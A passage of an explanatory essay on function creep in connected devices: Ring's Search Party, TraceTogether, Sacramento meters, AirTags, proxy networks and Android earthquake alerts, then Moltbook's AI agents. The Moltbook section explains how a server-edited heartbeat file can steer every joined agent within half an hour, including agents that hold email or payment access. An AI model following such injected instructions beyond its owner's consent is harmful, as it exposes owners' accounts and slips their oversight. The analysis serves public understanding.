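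In early October 2025, soon after the launch, Siminoff emailed all Ring staff about Search Party. He wrote that its foundation, "first for finding dogs", would become one of the most important pieces of technology for Ring's mission, and that it was now possible to see a future in which "we are able to zero out crime in neighborhoods". According to The Independent, he also cited the hunt for the alleged killer of commentator Charlie Kirk as proof of the technology's value to law enforcement. 404 Media's *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand 'Search Party' Surveillance Beyond Dogs* made the email public the following February.

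In TechRadar's *Ring says its leaked plan to 'zero out crime in neighborhoods'*, a Ring spokesperson said that Siminoff had been speaking broadly about the long-term potential of "customer-controlled features" working together, and that no single feature was designed to end crime. The spokesperson said that Search Party used detection technology built for dogs and "does not process human biometrics or track people", and added that Siminoff writes such emails knowing that they may leak.

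The email does not set out a plan to search for people, and according to Android Authority's *Ring pushes back after 'zero out crime' email sparks privacy fears* (2026), Ring almost certainly had no plans for mass surveillance any time soon. Ring's answer describes what Search Party does today, whereas Siminoff was writing about what might be built on it, so both can be true. The owners whose cameras were taking part had heard only about dogs, but the email shows that, within weeks of the launch, the head of the company saw the dog search as the start of something larger.

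Also in October 2025, Ring and Flock announced a plan to work together. Flock sells licence-plate cameras and search software to police, and Krishnamoorthi was already investigating how authorities had used its network. Critics objected at once, including Techdirt in *Ring, Flock Safety Join Forces To Expand Law Enforcement Surveillance Networks* (2025). The plan was narrower than that title suggests. Police would have sent Community Requests through Flock's software, and owners would still have chosen whether to answer.

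Search Party drew some attention when it launched, but the main backlash followed a 30-second advertisement during the Super Bowl on 8 February 2026. In it, Siminoff said that one post of a dog's photo "starts outdoor cameras looking for a match". Blue rings spread out from houses on a map, and a box labelled "Milo Match" closed around the missing dog. Viewers quickly saw that the same kind of search could target a person. EFF warned that Ring might eventually combine face recognition with neighbourhood searches, and some customers returned their cameras. Siminoff later conceded that the imagery may have been "triggering" and promised fewer maps, according to Newser's *Leaked Ring Email*.

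Ring and Flock cancelled their planned integration on 12 February, four days after the advertisement. Ring said that the integration would have taken much more time and money than expected. Both companies said that it had never launched and that Flock had received no Ring customer videos (Flock Safety, *Flock and Ring Cancel Announced Community Requests Integration*, 2026). Fortune (2026) pointed out that Ring did not give the advertisement as a reason and that Search Party had nothing to do with Flock, so the timing alone does not show that the backlash caused the cancellation. Search Party, the feature in the advertisement, kept running. On 26 February Krishnamoorthi asked Ring for its documents on any use or potential use of Search Party to identify individuals.

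### The company's case

Ring defends Search Party by pointing to the lost dogs it has helped find and to camera owners' right to decide, one clip at a time, whether anyone else sees their footage. Amazon says the feature has helped bring home more than one dog a day since its launch. In Wichita, Kansas, a dog called Nyx escaped under a fence, and a neighbour's clip gave his owner her only lead. She found him within 15 minutes. A camera owner in Florida argued for automatic scanning because people who don't know a dog is missing have no reason to check their recordings.

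Engadget gives a more exact figure from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, of 99 dogs in 90 days. It calculates a success rate of about 0.005%, based on the roughly ten million pets that go missing in America each year. That comparison is harsh because nobody started a search for most of those pets. People made more than a million reports of lost or found pets in Ring's app in one year, and 99 dogs in 90 days is about 400 a year, or 0.04% of that number. But those reports include cats and pets that somebody had already found. Calculating a fair success rate would require the number of searches people started and an estimate of how many of the dogs would have come home anyway.

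The argument about control applies to who sees a clip, since an owner who receives an alert can keep the footage private, and a dog has no privacy to lose. It doesn't apply to the scan, because the owner made no comparable choice about that. It is reasonable to have the scan on by default, since most people never change their settings and a search across a handful of cameras would find very few dogs. But the same reasoning would apply to any other search Ring might want to add, including one for people.

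### The lawsuits over faceprints

Ring's Familiar Faces feature was the subject of lawsuits in 2026. The plaintiff in *Sigwalt v. Amazon*, a proposed class action, alleges that Ring scans and stores the faceprints of passers-by without their consent (Levine, 2026, *Amazon Ring 'Familiar Faces' Facial Recognition Class Action*). Charles Sigwalt, a Virginia resident, filed the case in federal court in Seattle (Рудич, 2026, *Amazon грозит суд на $5 млн из-за распознавания лиц в Ring*). In June 2026, Virginia residents also sued Google in federal court in California, making much the same claim about its Nest cameras and doorbells (Law360, *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection*).

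Amazon and Ring asked the court in September to dismiss the case against them. Kimery (2026), in *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*, reports two of their arguments. First, they argue that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their own faces. This is hard for a bystander to show, because they cannot see whether a doorbell has Familiar Faces switched on and have no access to the account where a faceprint would be. Second, they argue that the plaintiffs cannot use broader state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers did not authorize. Some places do have specific biometric laws, and EFF had seen reports that Amazon would not offer the feature in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, because of them. If the court accepts the second argument, bystanders' protection will depend heavily on which state they are in.

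No news outlet appears to have reported a ruling on the motion by early December 2026, so the claims remain allegations. Engadget's *Ring introduces better default encryption standards to address privacy concerns* noted in August that Familiar Faces was still running. Even if the plaintiffs win, Search Party might not be affected, because a search for a dog produces no faceprint.

### Encryption and the British launch

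Ring's largest change since the backlash is a new form of encryption. Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026), a white paper from August, describes a system in which the keys that unlock a customer's video change every five minutes. Ring holds a copy of each key in a sealed part of its servers for 24 hours, then deletes it. During that time, Ring can use the key only for features that are active on the customer's account. To process older video, Ring needs the customer's app to supply the key, which the app does only when the customer does something that requires it. Ring began a phased rollout in September, and Amazon says this encryption will become the default for all customers worldwide.

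The design should make past recordings much harder to search. If police asked Ring to look through last month's recordings from a whole district, Ring would no longer hold the keys to them. The design also addresses an older problem with staff access. In 2023 Ring settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, which had found that employees and contractors could view and download customers' videos for their own purposes.

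The encryption does less to restrict what Ring looks for in video from the last 24 hours. Ring does not mention Search Party or Familiar Faces in the paper, but a feature that is on by default would presumably count as active. A search for a dog that went missing this morning would fit within that period, as would a search for a person. Customers can shut Ring out by choosing end-to-end encryption, under which Ring never holds the keys. Ring says this disables several features, including person detection, video search and Familiar Faces.

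Wilmot (2026) reported in *Ring launches new feature that helps neighbours share local alerts* that Neighbours and Search Party would reach the United Kingdom in October 2026, and Ring's help page now lists both countries.

### Where the new function arrived

The four questions give a different answer at each step.

| Step | Who agreed? | To what? | What does the whole now do? | Who decided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
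| Doorbell | Owners | Seeing who is at the door | Makes many separate recordings | Each owner |
| Police requests, from about 2016 | Owners who answered | Handing over chosen clips | Lets police ask a neighbourhood for footage | Ring and police forces |
| Search Party, October 2025 | Owners who knew of it and left it on | Looking for lost dogs | Searches many owners' recordings after one post | Ring |
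| Familiar Faces, announced autumn 2025 | Owners who turned it on | Recognising their visitors | Measures faces, one household at a time | Ring, then each owner |
| Flock link, October 2025 to February 2026 | Nobody | Nothing, as it never launched | Nothing new | Ring and Flock, who dropped it |
| Advertisement, February 2026 | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing new | Ring |

The cameras gained their new function in October 2025 with Search Party, which let a single post start a software search of their footage. One could argue for an earlier date, because police requests had already turned the doorbells into a source of evidence. That was also function creep, since people had bought them to watch their own doors, but a request to a hundred owners produced only what those owners were willing to look for themselves.

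Ring knew what the feature did when it made that decision. About four months after the search network began running, the advertisement publicly raised the question of whether Ring was entitled to decide for owners who had never heard of the feature and for everyone who walks past their houses.

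## Phones, trackers, meters and home connections put to other uses

Ring wrote the software that turned its cameras into a search network, but a fleet of devices can also gain a function that its maker neither built nor wanted. Police, stalkers, criminals and companies have all found new uses for devices already in people's pockets and homes. One of the companies' uses benefited millions of people.

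### Contact tracing and the police in Singapore

In 2020 Singapore's government released TraceTogether, an app for tracing the contacts of people with Covid-19. Nearby phones running the app exchanged temporary IDs over Bluetooth, and each phone kept a list of the IDs it received. A user who tested positive uploaded this list, which health officials used to find people who might have caught the virus.

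Singapore's government told users on the website of its COVID-19 contact tracing app that their data would be used only for contact tracing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Singapore's COVID-19 contact tracing app can be used in criminal investigations* (2021). It added that third parties could not identify or track anyone, because the phones exchanged only temporary IDs. That claim was reasonable for third parties, but officials needed to be able to link IDs to people in order to warn them. Once the government had a user's list of IDs, it could therefore learn whom that user had been close to, which is just as useful in a murder investigation.

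Singapore's police could obtain data from the contact-tracing app TraceTogether, even though nobody had decided at launch that the app should serve them. The Criminal Procedure Code already let them obtain any data for a criminal investigation, so the app did not have to change. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the country's Smart Nation programme, had said in June 2020 that the app would be "purely" for contact tracing. He later admitted to Parliament that he had not realised the code applied, as the newsletter We, The Citizens recounts. Once he realised, he considered asking his colleagues to change the law but decided against it. The police had meanwhile used the data in one murder investigation.

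The public found out on 4 January 2021, after Christopher de Souza, a member of Parliament, asked whether the police could use the data. Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, answered for the home affairs ministry that they could. The police could also use data from SafeEntry, the national check-in system, and BluePass, a contact-tracing device for migrant workers, according to *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* by the American think tank CSIS. By then almost 80% of the country's 5.7 million people were using TraceTogether. It is hard to say how much of that uptake came from trust in the original promise, because people had also heard that the app or its companion token would soon be compulsory in public places, according to Must Share News' *SNDGO Acknowledges Error In Not Stating That Police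 Can Access Data*.

Four days later the government acknowledged that it had been wrong not to tell people that the code applied. In *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), the Ministry of Digital Development and Information promised a law restricting police use to seven kinds of serious offence. The government brought the bill to Parliament on 1 February under a certificate of urgency, according to the ministry's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021). It responded quickly, but the error it admitted was a failure to disclose police access, and the police kept that access for the gravest crimes, where they were most likely to want it.

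### Electricity meters in Sacramento

Customers of the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a public electricity company in California, have smart meters that record each home's power use and report it to the utility, which needs the data for billing. A household can hardly refuse a meter and still have electricity.

Growing cannabis indoors takes strong lamps that run for many hours a day, so heavy electricity use can be a clue to it, but also to electric heating, a large family or medical equipment. An officer with one suspect could ask a utility about one address. Because the utility holds everybody's readings, it can also search all the customers in a zip code and hand over the names and addresses of those who use a lot of power.

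SMUD and the police did this for more than a decade, according to EFF, which represented the plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed over the programme in September 2022. EFF says they went through the data of thousands of residents without suspecting any of them individually. In January 2026 the Sacramento County Superior Court ruled that SMUD had broken a state law on the confidentiality of customers' electricity data (*Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate*, 2026).

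The ruling shows how a safeguard can weaken. California law let a utility give customer data to the police for an "ongoing investigation". SMUD drafted a request form with that phrase preprinted, and the police regularly used the form to ask for data by zip code. An officer could therefore meet the legal condition by filling in the form, without naming a suspect and whether or not there was an investigation. Both organisations then had paperwork to support the disclosure.

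The court ordered SMUD to stop giving police customer information by zip code where there is no ongoing investigation. EFF describes the ruling as the end of a dragnet, which is true of the practice the court examined, but the order is narrower than that word implies. The court rejected the claim that the searches violated California's constitution, found in favour of the city and its police chief on every count, and declined to tell SMUD how to use its discretion. The meters and the database have not changed. The police can presumably still ask about a suspect's address, and they might argue that a genuine investigation justifies a request for a whole area.

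### Lost keys and stalkers

Apple began selling the AirTag, a coin-sized tracker for keys and luggage, in April 2021. The tag contains no satellite receiver and has no phone connection, so it cannot work out or report where it is. It relies on strangers' phones instead, in four steps:

1. The tag broadcasts a Bluetooth signal that contains a public key, a number with which anybody can lock a message that only the tag's owner can unlock.
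2. An Apple device that happens to be near picks up the signal and uses the key to encrypt its own location.
3. The device uploads the encrypted location to Apple, which cannot read it.
4. The tag's owner downloads the location and decrypts it.

Apple had already built this network to find lost phones and laptops, and Apple devices take part unless their owners turn the setting off. Owners don't notice when their phones report a tag. Each phone can detect a tag only within a few metres, but there are enough phones to find one almost anywhere people go.

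Passing iPhones can report the location of an Apple tag just as well when somebody has hidden it in a former partner's car. Within months of the launch, people were reporting unfamiliar tags in their coats, bags and vehicles. Apple switched on the network, but stalkers put it to this new use, with the unknowing help of passers-by. The network's strong encryption hides the tag's location from Apple and from anyone who intercepts it, but it doesn't protect the victim, because the stalker holds the key.

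Apple built some safeguards against unwanted tracking into AirTags from the start. An iPhone could warn its owner that an unknown AirTag was moving with them, and a tag that had been away from its owner for three days would make a sound when someone moved it. Apple cut that period to between 8 and 24 hours in June 2021. Apple released an app for Android users in December 2021, but they had to suspect they were being tracked and start a scan themselves. Google began adding automatic warnings about unknown AirTags to Android in July 2023. In May 2024, Apple and Google introduced a shared standard that lets both kinds of phone also warn about compatible trackers from other makers.

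Warning people that a tag is following them is difficult, partly for technical reasons. A tag has to keep changing the identifier it broadcasts so that shops can't use it to track its owner, but a phone can recognise that the same tag is following its user only if the identifier stays the same for a while. Apple's compromise is to change the identifier much less often once the tag is away from its owner. The warnings also make tags less useful to honest buyers, because they alert a bicycle thief to the tracker. Both problems arise because the network can't distinguish a tag on a stolen bicycle from one being used to stalk someone.

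### Game players who mapped the streets

Pokémon Go players walk to real places to catch creatures that appear on their phone screens. The game's developer, Niantic, also invited them to scan landmarks with their cameras. Niantic Spatial, a spin-off, has trained a positioning system on about 30 billion images from players.

The system works out where a device is from its camera images. According to TechSpot's *Pokémon Go's AR data has been turned into centimeter-accurate navigation*, each image collected from players came with the phone's latitude and longitude, camera direction and motion sensor readings. With many pictures of a fountain from known positions, for example, software can learn how the fountain looks from any side and then calculate where a new picture was taken. The images cluster around more than a million places that the games encouraged people to visit, so the system had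 pictures of the same spots in different weather and light. Combining many players' scans reportedly lets the system locate a camera to within a few centimetres.

The first commercial customer is Coco Robotics, whose roughly 1,000 delivery robots have to navigate among tall buildings that interfere with satellite signals. This Is Game SEA's *Pokémon GO Data Now Used to Train Food Delivery Robot Navigation* dates the partnership to 10 March 2026. Niantic Spatial announced the partnership publicly.

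Popular Science's *'Pokémon Go' players unknowingly trained delivery robots with 30 billion images* emphasizes the players' ignorance, which was only partial. Every player had accepted terms of service that allowed data collection and use by third parties, and Niantic says that scanning was completely optional (The Daily Aus' *A new AI system was trained on 30 billion Pokémon GO images*). Players who scanned a fountain knew they were filming it, but they had no particular reason to expect that the footage would guide a delivery robot.

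Nothing has ended or limited this use, and the case for ending it is weak. A model of fountains and shopfronts doesn't reveal much about the people who filmed them, and the strongest complaint is probably that players did valuable work without pay. Fortune (2026) calls the project a mapping operation "funded entirely by its own users' enthusiasm". Control of the images is a less comfortable matter, because Niantic sold the game to Scopely for $3.5 billion in 2025, while Niantic Spatial kept the map data. People who play today therefore have accounts with Scopely, but Niantic Spatial decides who may buy a service built on players' scans. A system that can position a machine without satellites would interest armies as well as pizza shops, and players will have no say in whether armies can buy it.

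### Strangers' traffic through the living room

Every internet connection has an IP address, a number that websites use to estimate where a visitor is. A residential proxy network sells the use of other people's addresses. It routes a customer's traffic through a phone or television box in a stranger's home, so the traffic appears to come from that household. A single device would be of little use to a criminal because a bank could block it. With millions of devices, a customer can keep changing address and appear to be an ordinary household in almost any country.

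IPIDEA, a Chinese company, ran one of the largest of these networks. It offered to pay app developers to include its software development kit, a ready-made piece of code, in their apps. According to Google's findings, reported by SecurityWeek, a device with the code contacted one of IPIDEA's domains to find out which of about 7,400 servers to connect to, then relayed traffic for that server. Any connected fleet has a shared channel for instructions like this one, which IPIDEA used to route strangers' web traffic through the devices. Google found more than 600 Android apps that connected to those domains. IPIDEA also controlled several apps that offered a VPN, a private connection to the internet. The VPNs worked as advertised but also enrolled their users' devices in the proxy network.

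Google says that owners did not know their devices might carry other people's traffic. In iTnews' *Global proxy operator IPIDEA denies Google's malicious intent allegations*, IPIDEA replies that every app with its code must show a pop-up explaining this when it first starts. Both statements could be true, because developers may not have shown the required notice.

The customers included spies and thieves. In one week of January 2026, Google saw more than 550 threat groups using IPIDEA's addresses, including some from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia (Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*). IPIDEA says that anyone can abuse an open network, that it has never operated a botnet (a group of hijacked devices under one controller), and that its legitimate customers use it for tasks such as comparing prices. It checks customers' identities, partly by face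 recognition, and blocks over 3.4 million sensitive domain names. But it admits that some of its resellers skip the checks, which seriously weakens its defence.

Google announced on 28 January 2026 that it had gone to court to seize the domains that controlled the network's devices and had set Android's built-in security software to protect users automatically (Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026)). This removed the command channel remotely. Google said it had reduced the number of devices available to proxy operators by millions.

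The effect on the wider trade was smaller. On 2 July Google acted with the FBI and others against a second network, NetNut, which it estimated at 2 million devices or more. Many were smart televisions and streaming boxes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) acknowledges that an operator that loses its own devices starts buying capacity from competitors and reselling it, as Google had learned from IPIDEA. In one week of June, Google had counted 316 separate clusters of malicious activity on suspected NetNut addresses. The devices' owners risked having their own traffic blocked because of what others had done through their connections, and intruders could use those connections to reach other devices in the house.

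Google is the source for most of this evidence, and IPIDEA complains that Google never contacted it before publishing. But IPIDEA itself concedes that it did not control who was using its customers' connections, and the households had even less control.

### Phones that detect earthquakes

Android's earthquake alert system is the strongest argument for putting devices to uses their owners never planned. Every Android phone has an accelerometer, a motion sensor that rotates the screen when someone turns the phone. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) explains how Google uses it to warn people about earthquakes.

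An earthquake sends out fast, fairly weak P-waves, followed by slower S-waves that do most of the damage. If a stationary phone detects something like a P-wave, it sends a signal and its approximate location to Google. A signal from one phone isn't enough to identify an earthquake, since a slammed door can also shake a table. But if many phones in one area detect shaking in a pattern that spreads outwards, Google's servers can estimate where the earthquake began and how strong it is. They then send alerts to phones the S-waves haven't reached. The alert is an ordinary notification for light shaking, but for strong shaking it takes over the screen and makes a loud noise.

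In 2020 Google began using phones to detect earthquakes around the world, at first to inform people who searched for "Earthquake near me", as Spooner (2021) wrote on the company's blog. In April 2021 it began sending alerts based on those detections, starting in New Zealand and Greece. The system is on by default in most Android phones, according to Ars Technica's *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* (2025). Galderic Lastras, a geologist at the University of Barcelona, calls it "unintentional" citizen science in Science Media Centre Spain's *Android earthquake early warning system proves effective on smartphones*.

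Using phones to detect earthquakes has a large benefit because networks of purpose-built sensors are expensive. On the west coast of the United States, Android passes on warnings from ShakeAlert, which has 1,675 such sensors, according to Google. Many earthquake-prone countries have nothing comparable. About 250 million people could get early warnings in 2019, and Stogaitis puts the figure for 2025 at 2.5 billion, an increase due mostly to Android. In October 2026 Google extended the system from 98 countries and regions to more than 200, and said it had delivered over a billion alerts since 2021 (Kerns, 2026, *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter*).

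Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2025) report in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over its first three years. Google has since cut the median error in its first estimate of an earthquake's magnitude from 0.50 to 0.25. The best-documented success is a magnitude 6.2 earthquake off the Turkish coast in April 2025. Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* that the phones detected it 5.3 seconds after it started and that Google alerted over 16 million users. (Google's earlier account reported more than 11 million alerts.) The median warning before weak shaking was 56 seconds, and 99% of alerts were correct. People who faced moderate to strong shaking had between a few seconds and 20 seconds of warning, enough to get off a ladder or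 under a table.

Across all earthquakes, however, only 36% of users who gave feedback had received the alert before they felt anything, while 28% received it during the shaking and 23% after it. Phones are also scarce in thinly populated areas and absent from the sea floor, where many of the largest earthquakes begin.

Google's earthquake alert system failed on 6 February 2023, when a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Türkiye at 04:17. That earthquake and a second one the same day killed more than 55,000 people. Google's software estimated the first at between 4.5 and 4.9. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so even the higher estimate understated the energy by a factor of more than 20,000. Ten million people could have received the loud alert, with up to 35 seconds of warning, but Google sent 469 (BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey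 earthquake severity*). Half a million phones got the quiet notification, which would not have woken anybody. When Google's researchers later changed the software and simulated the same earthquake, it produced 10 million loud alerts.

In June 2026, two earthquakes struck Venezuela, the larger with a magnitude of 7.5 (The News International's *How Android phones warned users seconds before Venezuela's earthquake* (2026)), testing Google's improved system on a very large earthquake. The country has no national warning system. Google's alerts reached about 11.4 million users, some of them up to two minutes before the strongest shaking, according to The Yeshiva World's *How Google's Android Earthquake Alert System Warned Millions Before Venezuela's Deadly Quake*. A detailed evaluation like the one for the Turkish earthquake of 2025 would show how many of those users got the loud alert in time.

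### Why people accept the earthquake system

By the definition used here, the earthquake system is function creep, because Google turned phones people had already bought into seismometers without first asking anyone. Lastras notes that a private company, rather than Spain's civil protection service, now decides when to warn the Spanish public. Yet the system has drawn far less anger than Search Party. Its output, default setting and openness could each explain the difference.

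The default setting explains little, because Search Party and Apple's tracker network are also on by default. Detection doesn't depend on it either. Earthquake Network, an older phone-based system, works only on phones whose owners have installed its app, and only while they are charging. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* reports that it gave up to 58 seconds of warning before strong shaking in the same Turkish earthquake that Google misjudged. Having detection on by default mainly helps it reach more people, since few install an earthquake app before their first earthquake. That is a good reason for the default here, because the owner of the phone that does the sensing also gets the warning, whereas a passer-by outside a Ring camera gets nothing in return.

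Openness doesn't explain why people tolerate Google's earthquake warning system either. Google announced the system and published its methods in *Science*, but Ring was also open about Search Party, which it advertised during the Super Bowl, and the publicity set people against it. Google has also been less open about failure. It told the BBC in 2023 that the system had "performed well" in Türkiye, and more than two years passed before its researchers published what had gone wrong. Harold Tobin, who directs a seismic network in the American north-west, worries that governments might decide they need no warning system of their own because Google has one. Governments can judge whether they need their own only if Google reports its misses promptly. Openness therefore matters a great deal for whether people should rely on the system.

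Suppose Google used the phone sensors behind its earthquake alerts, with the same default setting and the same publicity, to detect when thousands of people in a city centre began to march, and sold the police a warning. Many people who welcome the earthquake alerts would be appalled, because the new alert would report what people were doing to someone with power over them, rather than warn people in danger that the ground was shaking. The data that leaves the phone also matters. A brief signal with a rough location, sent only when a still phone shakes, is hard to put to other uses. It is much easier to repurpose a stored history of everyone's movements, such as the one Google once kept and police learned to search.

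This explanation is partly guesswork, because the available survey covered people's views of the alerts they received, not of their phones' role as sensors. Of more than 1.5 million people who answered a questionnaire attached to the alerts, 85% found them very helpful, but many may not have known that their phones were also sensors. Stogaitis describes the off switch as a way to stop receiving alerts and does not mention whether the phone also stops reporting shaking.

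### Comparing the six cases

| Case | What owners accepted | What the whole did | Who switched it on | How it came to light | What ended or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether | Tracing Covid-19 contacts | Showed police who had been near whom | Existing police powers, which a minister left in place | A question in Parliament, January 2021 | A 2021 law limited police use to serious offences |
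| Smart meters in Sacramento | Metering for electricity bills | Picked out heavy users across a zip code | The utility and police | A lawsuit, filed in 2022 | A 2026 court order, for requests without an ongoing investigation |
| AirTag | Finding lost things | Let stalkers follow people | Apple built the network, stalkers misused it | Victims who found tags | Warnings on iPhones, then automatic ones on Android too from 2023 |
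| Niantic's scans | Playing a game, with optional scanning | Guides delivery robots | Niantic and its spin-off | The company's announcement | Nothing |
| IPIDEA | An app, perhaps with a notice about traffic | Hid the origin of strangers' traffic | IPIDEA and app developers | Security researchers, including Google's | Google's action in January 2026, though rivals sell similar access |
| Earthquake alerts | A phone | Detects earthquakes and warns people | Google | Google's announcement | Owners can turn alerts off |

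All six cases became known, so they can't show how common such uses are. They probably also make discovery look easier than it is, because the table can't include a police force that is never sued or a stalker whose victim never finds the tag.

Safeguards often depended on people with little reason or power to enforce them. Balakrishnan promised that TraceTogether was only for contact tracing, but the Criminal Procedure Code gave the police access to its data anyway. SMUD relied on the police to have a real investigation, but gave them a pre-printed statement saying they had one. IPIDEA left it to app developers to inform device owners and to resellers to check customers, though both earned money by letting more people in.

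When anyone imposed a limit, it narrowed the use but left the capability in place. Singapore's police kept access for serious crimes, Sacramento's utility still holds the readings, and phones still report the position of every AirTag they pass. Google came closest to removing a capability when it cut IPIDEA's devices off from their servers. The proxy operators responded by renting devices from one another.

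## What happens when many people's AI agents connect

An AI agent can use any tool its owner connects, while a doorbell camera or an electricity meter has a fixed set of sensors. In early 2026, thousands of people linked their agents through Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Their activity there produced the first large public record of how a fleet of consumer agents behaves.

### How an agent joins Moltbook

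The agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that stays active on its owner's computer and takes requests through messaging apps. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes its three parts. The gateway manages connections and runs tools. Skills are text files that each explain how to do one thing. The heartbeat is a timer that wakes the agent, every 30 minutes by default, to work through a checklist. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) reports that by March 2026 OpenClaw had more than 2 million monthly users and that users had published more than 10,700 skills in its public registry.

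Moltbook opened in late January 2026 with the same layout as the discussion site Reddit, including posts, comments, votes and communities for particular topics. An agent joins in four steps:

1. The owner installs the Moltbook skill, then confirms by email and with a post on X that the agent is theirs.
2. The agent reads the skill file and, as the file directs, adds a Moltbook check to its heartbeat checklist.
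3. Every 30 minutes the agent downloads a file called heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server and follows it. (Before 5 February the interval was four hours.)
4. The steps in the file take the agent through reading the feed, perhaps commenting, and perhaps writing a post.

The owner decides only at the first step. After that, the agent follows whatever version of heartbeat.md is on the server, and the owner doesn't have to read or approve new versions. Because all the agents follow the same file, whoever edits it can give every running agent new instructions within about half an hour, although each owner agreed to a social feature.

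Nothing limits the file to social matters either, and an agent that also handles its owner's email or payments still has access to them when it reads the file. Whether the agent would act on an instruction unrelated to Moltbook depends on the model and on the permissions its owner has set.

### What happened when the file changed

Moltbook's operators edited their instruction files several times in the first weeks, and the Internet Archive kept copies. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 of these copies, found six changes, and measured the agents' activity before and after each one.

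The clearest effect followed a rewrite of heartbeat.md around 1 March, which added an instruction not to post "just because it's been a while". Posts per day fell by 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616, although only four days of data follow the change. Other instructions in the same rewrite had much less effect. One made replying to activity on an agent's own posts the first priority, but the share of threads in which the author took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%. Another was to upvote anything the agent enjoyed, and the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

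Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits and explicit checklist steps work, while general encouragement does not. Their largest figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems. On 8 February Moltbook limited new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, and first-day activity fell by 88%. But the average new agent went from about 29 comments to fewer than one, far below the limit, so something else must have contributed. In the same week, bulk posts filled the site and commenting almost stopped, which suggests that a different kind of account was arriving. None of the paper's six comparisons has a control group.

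The instruction files also affected what agents wrote. In the first days, agents wrote about "my human" in 17.2% of posts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) traced the phrase, an apparent sign of an emerging shared culture, to Moltbook's own skill file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day.

### How many agents and how many people

Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that 184,909 agents, about 12% of those registered, posted or commented between 27 January and 6 October 2026. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell more than tenfold. By October, only a few tens of new agents became active each day, though the site still gained roughly 10,000 posts a day.

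The number of people is harder to establish. The security company Wiz, cited by De Marzo and colleagues, attributed the 1.5 million registrations to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each. Its count included registrations that never became active. Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, found that all but eight of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles had a single agent. But those accounts are weak evidence of separate people, because one person can open many and 71% had a default picture and no description.

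In *Agents in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Mei and colleagues found signs of common control, such as numbered names and duplicate posts, in 13.7% of 27,269 agents over the first nine days. The largest campaign posted the same message 2,411 times under 136 names. For questions of consent, the number of people matters more than the number of accounts, because 88 agents with one owner have only that person's consent.

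### Who started the viral behaviour

Moltbook became famous because its agents seemed to do things nobody had asked for. They debated their own consciousness, founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, and wrote manifestos against humanity. If this behavior had been spontaneous, it would have been a striking case of a fleet of agents gaining a function just by interacting.

Li tested this using the heartbeat. An agent left to this timer posts at fairly even intervals, and prompts from a person make the intervals less even. For each account with at least three posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. A result below 0.5 indicated that the agent was posting on its timer, and one above 1 indicated that a person was prompting it. Of 7,807 accounts, 26.5% scored below 0.5, 36.8% scored above 1, and the rest fell in between.

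Li then looked up who had first posted each of six viral themes. Three, including the consciousness claims and Crustafarianism, began with irregular accounts. The anti-human manifestos began with an account in the middle range, and the other two first posters had written too little to classify. Li also checked which accounts returned first after a security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall, which is consistent with people attending to them closely.

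Li calls the viral stories "overwhelmingly human-driven", but three cases out of six are too few to support that claim. Irregular timing also does not always mean that someone was typing. In the data of Zerhoudi and colleagues, 99 of the 100 most active long-lasting agents had irregular timing, and many acted at intervals too short for a person. A script can produce that pattern, but somebody has to write and start the script, so there is still no good evidence that agents began any of these themes by themselves.

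A few people could also look like many. In Li's data, four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments, almost all of them on one day. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, and Li concludes that one person ran all four.

### Whether the agents worked together

Even if people started the famous themes, the agents could still have cooperated on something useful but less newsworthy. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026), the later version of the Molt Dynamics study, looked for this in the first three weeks of technical discussions. Of 60,045 technical threads, only 164 had at least three agents, five comments and one technical keyword and lasted at least half an hour. Yee and Koh scored each of these threads from 0 to 1 and counted 0.5 or more as a success. About 11 threads (6.7%)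 succeeded. The cooperative threads scored 0.88 standard deviations lower than similar threads with a single agent.

The 6.7% figure is hard to interpret because nobody had given these agents a task. The score is based 30% on whether a thread contains code, 20% on tests, 20% on whether the code is valid Python, and 30% on the quality of the comments. A thread that solved somebody's problem in plain English could presumably score no more than 0.3 and would count as a failure. Yee and Koh also warn that harder problems may attract more agents, which would make cooperation look worse than it is. The result is reasonable evidence that agents on Moltbook rarely built software together, but it doesn't measure how well they could have done so.

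*Form Without Function* covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days and finds little conversation of any kind:

- 91.4% of authors whose posts received comments never commented in their own thread.
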